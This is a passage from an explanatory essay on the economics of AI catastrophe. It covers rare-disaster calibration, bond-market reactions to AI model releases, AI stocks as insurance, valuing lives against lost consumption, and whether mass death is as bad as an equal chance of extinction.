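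Published estimates of that overall cost run from about 14% to 30% of consumption. Martin's 2008 estimate is 14% with γ = 4, or about 25% with γ = 3 and more impatience. He calculated it from people's preferences and the ratio of consumption to wealth, without a list of disasters. Martin and Pindyck note that most of his 14% comes from disaster risk. Barro's 2009 estimate is about 20%. Pindyck and Wang estimate that eliminating all shocks above 5% would be worth 30% of consumption, and that eliminating those above 10% would be worth 15%.

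### Recovery

Many of these estimates treat losses as permanent, but Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa found in 2013 that countries regain about half of lost GDP on average. If half of every loss came back immediately, the 21% in the first case above would fall to about 7%. The true figure is higher because recovery takes time and people are poorer in the meantime.

Recovery matters even more for severe disasters. With γ = 3, a permanent halving of consumption raises the shortfall by 300%, but if people regain half of what they lost, the lasting increase is 78%.

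Some countries have recovered strongly from economic disasters. Germany's GDP per person fell by 74% at the end of the Second World War, yet its growth from 1870 to 2006 averaged 2.1% a year, compared with 1.6% in the United Kingdom. But Germany could rebuild by trading with countries that the war had damaged much less, such as the United States, whose output grew strongly during the war. A worldwide AI disaster might leave no such partners, so the historical recovery rate could be too optimistic.

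### Carrying the numbers over to AI

To calibrate a model of AI disasters that people survive, an economist would start with their frequency. She can't use 7.9% a year, because that is the rate for wars, depressions and other crises that had nothing to do with AI, so she has to rely on forecasts or her own judgement. Suppose she assumes that AI will cut consumption by at least 10% once a century on average.

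She then needs a severity distribution, and might borrow one from the historical data. Finally, she needs γ, which she could set at 3, and a way to discount the future. Martin and Pindyck use impatience of 5%, population growth of 1% and consumption growth of 2%. Putting these numbers into their formula gives the following results, depending on which historical estimate of the tail she chooses:

| Historical estimate | β | Average loss | Share of disasters that take half or more | WTP to remove the risk |
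|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Pindyck's conversion | 7.3 | 21% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Barro and Jin, thin end of interval | 6 | 23% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Barro and Jin, central estimate | 4 | 28% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Barro and Jin, fat end of interval | 2.5 | 36% | 23% | 40% |

This calculation applies Barro and Jin's exponent to every fall of at least 10%, although they estimated it for the upper tail. Even so, the table shows that estimates based on the historical data are very imprecise. WTP ranges from 5.5% to 40% of consumption within a single confidence interval, and with γ = 4 the fat-tailed end of that interval would make the expected loss infinite. The calculation also assumes that AI disasters follow the same severity distribution as past ones, which is hard to justify.

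Barro and Ursúa explain that their method requires the frequency and size of disasters to be roughly stable over time and across countries. A new technology that could cause new kinds of disaster breaks that assumption. The mechanisms also differ, since a depression makes people poorer without destroying farmland or power stations, while an AI that attacked infrastructure might do far more damage. Data on depressions therefore can't establish the tail exponent for such attacks.

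The 152 crises also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Martin and Pindyck warn that many of them are manifestations of just three events: the two world wars and the Great Depression. All eight GDP falls of at least 50% happened in the Second World War. Without that war, the largest fall in the data would be Belgium's 48% in the First World War. Researchers therefore have only one event in which to study the halving of a modern economy, and it halved GDP in only about a fifth of the countries.

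The crises are also national, while the planner in an AI model usually cares about the whole world. A 3.6% annual risk for each country doesn't mean that world GDP has a 3.6% chance of falling by 10%. The world is fairly safe if disasters strike countries independently, but not if they strike everywhere at once, because no country is then in a position to help the others.

The worst crises are the most likely to leave gaps in the data. Malaysia and Singapore have no figures for much of the Second World War, so Barro and Ursúa exclude them to avoid underestimating the risk. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to compile the data. The record would contain no extinctions whether the past risk had been negligible or quite high. The data also measure output and consumption per person, so wartime deaths don't appear as losses.

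Risk aversion is easier to apply to AI because γ describes people's preferences rather than the disaster. The rare-disaster estimates of about 3 to 4 come from how people value protection against large losses, so they are more relevant to a severe AI disaster than estimates from everyday choices. But they are still indirect, and they partly depend on the same few events as the estimate of the tail. Barro and Ursúa find that their model no longer fits stock returns without wartime crises, which account for most of the largest economic declines. As Growiec and Prettner point out, none of this shows that γ describes people's attitude to extinction.

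The methods used to study past economic disasters are the part of that research that carries over best to AI risk. A modeller can use the same formulas with a forecast of AI disasters, add extinction as a separate outcome with its own probability, and see which assumptions change the answer.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

Asset prices might seem to get around the lack of historical data, since they can reflect investors' worries about an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 forum post that later became an academic paper. They reasoned that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high, whether investors expected it to go well or badly.

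In the simplest model, the real interest rate is impatience plus γ times the growth rate. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. With γ = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. Extinction risk also discourages saving, because a bond is worthless to an investor who dies before it pays out. A 1% annual risk adds about one percentage point. Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

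But a disaster that investors survive lowers interest rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that everyone's consumption halves while government bonds keep paying in full. With γ = 3, a dollar is worth eight times as much to people after the disaster, so they value the bond as insurance. In the same simple model, this lowers the interest rate by about seven percentage points, far more than a 1% extinction risk raises it. We therefore can't infer from low rates that investors think AI is safe. We also can't infer that they expect a survivable disaster, partly because real bonds may not pay in full. Barro and Ursúa think returns on government debt were probably sharply negative in some of the war years for which data are missing.

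Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus bringing forward their date for general AI.

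Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates to check whether the fall was due to chance. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, the fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release, but not over the longer window of 30 trading days on each side. For the 17 "good news" releases, it was significant over both windows.

The direction is surprising if good news about AI means faster growth. In a simplified model with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, since bonds are worthless in both. If changes in that probability explained the whole effect, it would have fallen by 2.9 points over the 30 releases, so investors would have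 started with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes surprisingly large.

They also tested the explanation by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so investors were reacting to something else as well.

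Faster growth from AI might not raise interest rates, for several possible reasons. Caleb Maresca argues that AI could speed up growth while shifting wealth away from the households whose saving determines bond prices. In his model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. By their calculations, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), an extra percentage point of productivity growth raises the fundamental value of US debt by 108%, while a point less lowers it by 87%. Because the gain exceeds the loss, greater uncertainty about AI would make the debt more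 valuable even if expected growth stayed the same.

Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which hardly moved around the releases. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The bond market seems to react to AI news, but nobody has worked out a probability of catastrophe from its reaction.

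Corporate investment gives better evidence about AI's possible gains. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) replaces the rare disasters of earlier models with rare productivity booms. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest roughly twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so the spending indicates how large a boom they expect. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the results as implying high expected growth with a lot of uncertainty. A modeller could use these results to estimate AI's benefits, but would still need other evidence for its risks.

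### AI stocks as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* uses stock prices to study an AI disaster that people survive. In its main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. AI stocks therefore pay well when the household is poorer, so it will pay extra for them as partial insurance.

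With γ = 4, a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other stocks 13.3 times. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, those ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because households can't benefit from the insurance if they die.

Under more extreme assumptions, the price of AI stocks becomes infinite, a result similar to Weitzman's infinity. This happens if output rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so that its consumption halves. Government transfers could prevent this. A 30% tax on AI owners would leave the household with about 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted over a quarter of the revenue.

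Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen used AI agents to generate nearly all of the paper. He warns in a preface that the paper's result about households blocking AI development is wrong as written, because it should have excluded extinction risk. The stock prices don't depend on that result.

Extinction risk is hard to infer from stock prices in this model. When the annual chance of a singularity is 0.8% and 5% of singularities cause extinction, AI stocks cost 20.2 times dividends and other stocks cost 12.1 times dividends. Prices are almost the same when the annual chance is 1% and 20% of singularities cause extinction, even though the annual risk of extinction is five times higher, at 0.2% rather than 0.04%. Investors pay for protection against singularities they might live through, so this difference in extinction risk barely affects what they pay.

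## How should lost lives be compared with lost consumption?

Records of consumption per person leave out everyone who died. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on what the survivors consumed, so those records barely show it. To put deaths and economic losses in one model, an economist needs an exchange rate between them. Martin and Pindyck derive one in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (final version 2021) and use it to compare pandemics with economic disasters. The paper isn't about AI, but its formula applies to any event that kills part of a population.

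### Turning a death into a fall in consumption

Martin and Pindyck use CRRA utility without Jones's constant ū. With γ = 2, utility is then −1/c, so a person with average consumption of 1 has a utility of −1. It isn't obvious what utility to assign to someone who has died. If death is modelled as zero consumption, the loss is infinite. If it is modelled as zero utility, as in Jones's model, she appears better off dead than alive. Losing 75% of her consumption would lower her utility from −1 to −4, and most people would still prefer that to dying, so death must reduce utility by more than 3.

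The value of a statistical life (VSL) shows how much more. Let w be a person's lifetime consumption and let her VSL be s times w. To avoid a small risk of death, p, she would pay p × s × w, which costs her p × s × w × u′(w) in utility. This must equal the expected loss from dying, which is p times the gap between u(w), her utility if alive, and v(w), the utility the model gives her if dead. The p cancels:

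u(w) − v(w) = s × w × u′(w)

Estimates of s mostly run from 3 to 10, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. With w = 1 and γ = 2, the right side is 7, so v is −8. A living person would have a utility of −8 if she consumed an eighth of the average. A death therefore reduces welfare by as much as an 87.5% fall in one person's consumption. For other values of γ above 1, it is equivalent to consumption falling to a fraction

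ε = [1 + (γ − 1)s]^(−1/(γ−1))

of its previous level. This is Weitzman's formula for his floor, with s in place of L. The equivalent fall is 74% for γ = 3 and 64% for γ = 4. It shrinks because the VSL fixes the loss from a death, while a higher γ makes any given fall in consumption more painful. (The paper prints 73% and 58%, which don't match its own formula.)

The choice of 7 is in the middle of the evidence. Martin and Pindyck multiply US consumption of about $41,000 a year by 40 years to get $1.6 million, so s = 7 implies a VSL of $11.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million in its updated table, which makes s about 6.3 with the $56,000 of annual consumption that Jones uses. But a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist found $3 million to $4 million, or s of roughly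 2. Governments aren't unanimous about using such figures. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a money value on lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considers its past estimates too uncertain.

### Killing some people or impoverishing everyone

Suppose a disaster kills 5% of people and leaves everyone else's consumption unchanged. With γ = 2, the shortfall is 1 for each survivor and 8 for each person killed, which averages 1.35. The average would be the same if everyone lived but consumed 1/1.35, or 74%, of what they did before. Killing 5% of people is therefore as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%.

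The same calculation for other death tolls gives:

| Share of people killed | Equivalent cut in everyone's consumption, γ = 2 | Equivalent cut, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 26% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% | 35% |
| 50% | 78% | 65% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 74% |

When losses are small, deaths count about seven times as much as an equal percentage loss of consumption. Killing 1% of people adds 0.07 to the average shortfall, while cutting consumption by 1% adds about 0.01. This ratio is s, which is why the choice of the value of a statistical life (VSL) matters so much.

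The ratio falls as disasters get larger, because the shortfall from deaths is always 7 times the share of people killed, while each further cut in consumption adds more than the last. Killing half of humanity adds 3.5 times as much to the shortfall as halving everyone's consumption. The two are equal at six-sevenths, or about 86%, where each adds 6. Beyond that point, cutting consumption adds more than killing the same share of people. At 95%, the consumption cut adds 19 and the deaths add 6.65. With γ = 3, the reversal comes at about 69%.

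The reversal is hard to accept because someone with 5% of today's average US consumption would have about $2,800 a year, more than many people live on now. Jones's function has the same problem when applied to very poor survivors, and an economist can fix it the same way, by capping a survivor's loss at the loss assigned to a death.

### Pandemics against economic disasters

Martin and Pindyck then let both kinds of disaster strike at random, with γ = 3 and their usual rates of impatience and growth. In their low-risk case, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills an average of 4% of people. That gives a 14% chance of at least one pandemic in the next 20 years that kills 4% or more, and a 5% chance of one that kills 8% or more. For economic disasters, they use the distribution they derived from Barro and Ursúa's international data.

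In the high-risk case, pandemics are twice as frequent, which Martin and Pindyck consider consistent with epidemiologists' warnings about travel, drug resistance and bioterrorism. Economic disasters now follow the US data, so they are smaller but much more frequent. The last row of the table applies the paper's formula for removing both dangers at once:

| Willingness to pay (WTP), as a share of consumption forever | Low-risk case | High-risk case |
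|---|---|---|
| To prevent pandemics | 10% | 18% |
| To prevent economic disasters | 23% | 31% |
| To prevent both | 28% | 38% |

The 10% is a lot to pay to prevent a danger that kills fewer than one person in a thousand in an average year. Lowering s from 7 to 3 cuts the WTP for pandemics roughly in half. But even with s at 2 or 3, Martin and Pindyck find that society would give up 4% to 9% of consumption, which for the United States in 2018 was $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. Their case for spending more on pandemics therefore holds even if there is a large error in the VSL.

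Part of the WTP to prevent each danger is due to background risk from the other. In the low-risk case, pandemics account for about 13% of the WTP to prevent economic disasters. Economic disasters account for about 40% of the WTP to prevent pandemics according to the paper's text, but about a third according to its formula. In the high-risk case, the shares are 17% and 35%, respectively.

These effects depend on an odd assumption about the dead. With γ = 2, the model treats a dead person as if she consumed an eighth of what the living consume. When an economic disaster halves consumption, it doubles her shortfall too, from 8 to 16. Martin and Pindyck justify this link by pointing out that the dead leave their wealth to others. But an extra dollar then does eight times as much for the welfare of the dead as for that of the living, although the paper starts by assuming that money is worth more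 to the living.

If death had a fixed utility, as in Jones's model, both background effects would change direction. People made poorer by economic disasters would have less to lose by dying, and the cost of prevention would hurt them more. If a year of life today were worth seven years of consumption and the other low-risk numbers stayed the same, the WTP to prevent pandemics would be about 20% without economic disasters and 14% with them. Both figures exceed 10% because lives in Jones's model become more valuable, relative to consumption, as people get richer.

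Neither treatment fits the evidence well. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that when incomes rise by 10%, the value of a statistical life rises by only 5% or 6%. Their model implies a rise of 10%, and Jones's implies more. In *The Full Recession*, Córdoba, Ripoll and Yang (2020) criticize the kind of utility function Jones uses for making poor people's lives nearly worthless. They model attitudes to mortality risk separately, which keeps the value of life proportional to consumption and makes being alive better than being dead at any income. Their approach seems better suited to a disaster that leaves survivors poor, but it is more complicated.

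### A price for small risks

Martin and Pindyck warn that the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people pay to reduce small risks of death, may mislead when many people die at once. Summed over the US population, it comes to about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years (about $800 trillion). They conclude that summing individual VSLs overstates what society would pay to prevent such a disaster.

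Multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths, as Herzog does for AI, creates a serious problem because the total can exceed everything society has. With s = 7, this method values the death of a fifth of the population at 140% of everyone's lifetime consumption. The conversion with γ = 2 gives 58%, because it accounts for each further sacrifice of consumption hurting more than the last.

In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) assume that an uncontrolled pandemic would kill 0.81% of Americans, that each victim would lose 14.5 years of life, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Multiplying the three implies that avoiding the deaths would be worth 70.5% of one year's consumption. This falls to 41% after allowing, with γ = 2, for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. Hall and colleagues count years of life lost,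 while Martin and Pindyck count whole lives, and for AI the difference could be large. With the same allowance, avoiding a disaster that killed as many people but took 40 years from each would be worth 66% of a year's consumption.

Even with an agreed value of a statistical life (VSL), how much consumption society should give up to save lives depends on whose preferences count. Córdoba and colleagues find that the average person would give up 41% of a year's consumption to avoid 1.9 million American deaths from Covid-19, while the median voter, aged 46, would give up only 23%. A planner would give up between 11% and 73%, depending on how much she dislikes inequality. Much of this disagreement arises because Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old, so an AI disaster that struck all ages equally might produce less of it.

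The opposite worry is that the VSL is too low, because it is inferred from what people pay to reduce small risks of death, and they would surely pay more to avoid certain death than it implies. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Pindyck and Martin (2017) expected people to pay "much more than the VSL". The 2019 draft by Martin and Pindyck repeated this, but the 2020 draft says only that people might.

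They were right to retreat, because a person can't pay seven times her lifetime consumption. By Martin and Pindyck's own conversion, someone facing certain death would give up 87.5% of her lifetime consumption, or about $1.4 million, compared with a VSL of $11.2 million. *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021) estimates both quantities from one model, fitted to data on American households' spending, investments, health and insurance. It puts the VSL at $4.98 million but the "gunpoint value", the most a person would pay to avoid certain and immediate death, at only $251,000. An earlier version (2018) put them at $8.35 million and $447,000, so the levels are uncertain, but in both versions the VSL is close to 20 times the gunpoint value.

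As the risk of death grows, two opposing effects change how much a person will pay to reduce it. A person who will probably die anyway has little reason to save her money, so she will pay more for each percentage point of survival. But each payment leaves her poorer, and so less willing to make the next. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser illustrated the second effect with a toxic waste dump. A community might together pay $1 million to reduce the risk by 10%, but one person who bore all of that risk probably wouldn't. They argued that this effect dominates for large risks, and Hugonnier and colleagues' estimates support them. The payment someone would demand to accept a risk is a different quantity, because it isn't limited by what she owns. Perhaps no sum would persuade her to accept certain death.

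Whether AI risk is small in the relevant sense depends on whose estimate is used. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They put the average American's chance of dying in one of these within a decade at about 1%, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident. For a 1% risk, multiplying by s = 7 gives a WTP of 7% of consumption, and the conversion with γ = 2 gives 6.5%, so the result depends little on extrapolation. For a 10% risk, multiplication gives 70%, while the conversion gives 41% with γ = 2 and 31% with γ = 4. WTP to avoid a risk that large therefore depends much more on the utility function than on anything researchers have observed.

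### Extinction as an 87.5% loss

The conversion lets Martin and Pindyck include extinction, which their earlier framework couldn't. If γ = 2, killing everyone is equivalent to cutting everyone's consumption by 87.5% forever. Either adds 7 to the shortfall, while a permanent worldwide halving of consumption adds 1. A planner would therefore be indifferent between a 1% chance of extinction and a 7% chance of the halving. With γ = 3, the 7% falls to 4.7%, because the halving adds more to the shortfall while extinction still adds 7.

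How much consumption society would give up to avoid extinction still depends on how an economist sets the utility of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses log utility and finds that society would give up at least 70% of its yearly consumption to reduce a 10% risk of extinction from AI to zero. Martin and Pindyck's conversion, with log utility and s = 7, gives 50%. The first figure is higher partly because AI would have made the people who died much richer, and partly because the paper sets zero utility at bare subsistence instead of deriving it from the VSL.

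The 87.5% is the sum of the individual deaths and includes no separate loss for people who would never be born. Martin and Pindyck's full model counts some of them indirectly. It defines the dead as the gap between the actual population and what the population would have been without catastrophes. Without catastrophes the population grows by 1% a year, so the gap does too. If a disaster killed a million people, the model would count 1.28 million dead after 25 years, including descendants the victims would have had.

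But the model does this after every disaster, so extinction gets no extra weight. Deaths enter the model only as the frequency of disasters multiplied by the average share of people they kill. The low-risk pandemics kill 4% of people every 50 years on average, or 0.08% a year, so society would also give up about 10% of its consumption to remove a 0.08% annual chance of extinction. A population that had lost 4% of its members could make up the loss with more births, but the model assumes it never would.

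## Is killing a tenth of humanity as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction?

With 8 billion people alive, killing a tenth of humanity and a one-in-ten chance of extinction both mean 800 million expected deaths. Jones treats them as equally bad, as do Martin and Pindyck. But the equality depends on assumptions about survivors and future people, and changing one of these assumptions can make extinction risk look many times worse.

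Suppose N people are alive and the planner values each person's future at V. If a disaster kills a tenth of them, total welfare falls from NV to 0.9NV. A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of NV and a 10% chance of zero, so expected welfare is also 0.9NV. The two are equally bad if the planner adds up everyone's welfare, every death counts as an equal loss, survivors live as well as before, and the population stays a tenth below the path it would otherwise have followed. Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate meets the last condition, because a population that had lost a tenth of its members would grow at the same rate as before and never catch up.

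To see the effect of each assumption, we can ask what chance of extinction would be exactly as bad as losing a tenth of humanity for certain. When all the assumptions hold, this equivalent extinction risk is 10%.

### When the population grows back

A population that has lost a tenth of its members can recover, while an extinct one can't. Suppose a disaster kills a share ψ of people, and the gap between the actual population and its old path then closes at a rate r a year. After t years the gap is ψe^(−rt). If d is the effective discount rate, the discounted sum of the gap over all future years is ψ/(d + r). Extinction leaves a gap of 1 forever, which sums to 1/d. As a fraction of the cost of extinction, killing a share ψ therefore costs

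ψ × d / (d + r)

For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the equivalent extinction risks are:

| Rate at which the gap closes | d = 2% | d = 1% | d = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5% a year | 8% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2% a year | 5% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

At 2% a year, half of the gap closes in about 35 years. The loss from killing a share ψ is then half of ψ if d is 2%, Jones's baseline, but only about 5% of ψ if d is 0.1%. A patient planner cares mostly about the distant future, when the population has recovered. Recovery can be much slower, though. England's population took more than two centuries to return to its level before the Black Death, partly because the plague kept coming back.

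A planner who adds up welfare treats the new people who close the gap as full compensation for those who died, provided their lives are equally good. Many people would reject that. If she counts only people alive when disaster strikes, later births make no difference. The equivalent extinction risk is then 10% again at any discount rate, because the loss from extinction is also limited to people who already exist.

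The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for setting extinction apart from other disasters in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the survivors' descendants might continue it for vastly longer.

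The formula above can't test this claim, because it breaks down for very large losses. After a disaster that kills 99% of people, closing 2% of the gap in a year would require the survivors to triple their numbers. A more realistic assumption is that their population grows two percentage points a year faster than it would have without the disaster, so they need about 230 years to catch up. With d at 0.1%, killing 99% of people is 16% as bad as extinction, so Parfit is right by a wide margin. With d at 2%, it is 94% as bad, and the death of the last 1% adds little. His ranking holds only if d is below about 0.4%. Most of the economic models use higher rates, though Parfit himself opposed discounting people's welfare just because they live later. The calculation also leaves out any loss of industrial capacity, which could slow or prevent regrowth.

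### Richer survivors and fewer ideas

A planner could care about average welfare among the people alive at each moment instead of total welfare. If a disaster killed a tenth of them and left the others' consumption unchanged, the average wouldn't change, so the planner would count no loss. Extinction leaves nobody to average over, so she has to assign it a value. If she chooses zero, a 10% chance of extinction lowers expected average welfare by 10%, while the equivalent extinction risk of killing a tenth of humanity is zero.

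Few economists would defend this result, but some use average welfare without saying so. Millner points out that Weitzman's model has no population in it, so it can cover deaths only if we read it as a model of average welfare. He calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero while the number of people stays the same.

Average welfare can even rise when people die. Suppose 90 people have a utility of 6 and ten poorer people have a utility of 4, for an average of 5.8. A disaster that killed the ten would raise the average to 6. (In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, total welfare has a similar defect, but only for deaths of people who consume less than a seventh of the US average.)

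Survivors might also become richer. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people but left the fields intact, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. Martin and Pindyck cite two studies of how epidemics can raise later welfare. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argued that European incomes stayed high after the plague because richer people moved into unhealthy cities and paid for more wars, both of which kept the population down. Alwyn Young projected that AIDS would leave many South African orphans with less schooling, but that lower fertility and scarcer labour would still raise later generations' consumption.

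Suppose land and machines account for 30% of output and labour for the rest. Killing a tenth of the population then reduces output by about 7% and raises output per survivor by 3.2%. With Jones's utility function and γ = 2, the utility of a survivor with average US consumption rises from 6 to 6.03, so average welfare rises slightly. Total welfare still falls by 9.5%, because the gain to survivors is tiny compared with the lives lost. Much of the gain would also be temporary in a modern economy, since machines wear out and a smaller population needs fewer new ones. It would have lasted longer in the medieval economy, where farmland played a far larger part.

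Fewer people also produce fewer ideas. In semi-endogenous growth models, ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so lasting growth requires ever more researchers. Jones notes that, in such a model, raising growth from 2% to 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast.

If a disaster killed a tenth of all researchers, technology would at first improve by 1.8% a year instead of 2%. The growth rate would gradually recover, but technology would stay behind its old path until the number of researchers caught up. If the level of technology eventually varies with the cube root of the number of researchers, a permanent 10% loss leaves technology 3.5% lower than it would have been. That almost exactly cancels the 3.2% gain from having more land and machines per person, so the fall in total welfare is back to 10%.

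Neither effect matters much next to the deaths if the planner cares about total welfare, but together they determine whether a planner who cares about average welfare counts the disaster as good or bad. AI could also weaken the link between population and ideas. Jones observes that once machines can produce ideas, the number of human researchers may no longer limit growth, so survivors who still had working AI systems that do research might lose little progress.

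Some economists use a compromise between total and average welfare. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, compare climate policies using "number-dampened" welfare, in which extra people add less to welfare than they would in a simple sum. A simple version multiplies average welfare by the population raised to a power between 0, which gives average welfare, and 1, which gives total welfare. With a power of one half, killing a tenth of humanity reduces welfare by 5.1%, so it is as bad as a 5.1% chance of extinction.

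Méjean and colleagues find that a preference for large populations favours the most ambitious climate policy, as does low aversion to inequality between generations. Their later study, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), finds that very high inequality aversion also favours strict policy. It reduces the weight on ordinary damage to future generations, who will probably be richer, but increases the weight on a catastrophe. An earlier version, *When opposites attract*, explains that high inequality aversion makes a future with a small and relatively poor population especially unattractive. At either extreme of inequality aversion, the preference for large populations hardly affects the best policy. The choice between total and average welfare may therefore matter less for an AI disaster that impoverishes its survivors than for one that kills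 people but leaves the survivors no poorer.

### Critical levels and counting the dead

Total welfare has a well-known drawback, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However well off a population is, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which avoids this by counting a life as an improvement only if its utility is above some level α. With N people and average utility ū*, welfare is

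N × (ū* − α)

The critical level alone doesn't make the two outcomes unequal. A certain loss of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance of extinction both reduce this expression by a tenth, whatever α is, as long as ū* stays the same.

The critical level matters a great deal when survivors become poorer. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, suppose everyone starts with average US consumption and the critical level α is 3, half of their utility. A disaster kills a tenth of them and cuts the others' consumption by three-quarters, to about $10,000 a year. The survivors' utility falls to 3, so they add nothing to welfare, and the planner considers the disaster as bad as extinction. Measured by total welfare, the loss would be 55%. If the survivors were even slightly poorer, the critical-level planner would prefer extinction, although their lives would still be worth living by the model's standards.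 Millner accepts this kind of ranking to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

Millner also finds that critical-level welfare weakens the effect of Weitzman's fat tail. As consumption approaches zero, people die, so fewer remain to suffer the worst poverty. With γ = 2, the expected loss stays finite if the population falls proportionally faster than consumption. This result comes from multiplying by the population, N, so total welfare has the same advantage. Millner still can't rule out an infinite loss unless utility has a lower limit.

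Martin and Pindyck considered a version of the critical-level approach that measures consumption above the minimum needed for a tolerable life. They rejected it because they saw no obvious way to set the minimum, and because consumption in their model could fall below it. Instead, they count the dead, because living people have negative utility in their model and mass death would otherwise raise welfare. This negative utility also means that faster natural population growth reduces welfare, which Martin and Pindyck describe as consistent with the views of environmentalists. Counting the dead does make killing a tenth of humanity as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because each death reduces welfare by the same amount.

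### Does it matter if people die together?

In the discussion so far, extinction is worse only because of what happens afterwards. A planner might also think it worse for many people to die in one event than for the same number to die separately. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define "catastrophe aversion" as a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. Losing a tenth of humanity for certain has no spread, while a 10% chance of extinction has the largest spread possible for the same average.

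Suppose the harm from a disaster is the share of people it kills raised to some power. If the power is 2, killing a tenth of humanity causes a harm of 0.01, while a 10% chance of extinction causes an expected harm of 0.1, ten times as much. If the power is below 1, the planner is "catastrophe accepting" and prefers the 10% chance of extinction.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an example that makes catastrophe aversion seem reasonable. One environmental problem will certainly kill 200 people, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected deaths are equal, but Sunstein would give priority to the second problem, because losing two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. His reasoning is based partly on the effects on the surviving society, not only on people dying together.

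Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, make the planner risk-averse about total welfare over time. They study a climate collapse that could come at any date. If X is the sum of utility up to the collapse, their planner values it at

(1 − e^(−εX)) / ε

where a higher ε means more risk aversion. Each extra unit of X is worth less than the one before, so an early collapse, which leaves X very small, is especially bad. This planner discounts the future only because it may never arrive, and doesn't value later generations less for being born later. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, had already developed the approach.

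Bommier and colleagues compare this planner with a standard one who discounts the future out of impatience, at a rate θ. They choose ε so that both use the same discount rate when the risk of collapse is constant. If µ is the yearly risk, the risk-averse planner will pay 1 + θ/µ times as much to reduce it. With θ at 1.5% and µ at 0.1%, that is 16 times as much. In their climate simulation, switching to the risk-averse planner has a similar effect on policy to making collapse 100 times as likely.

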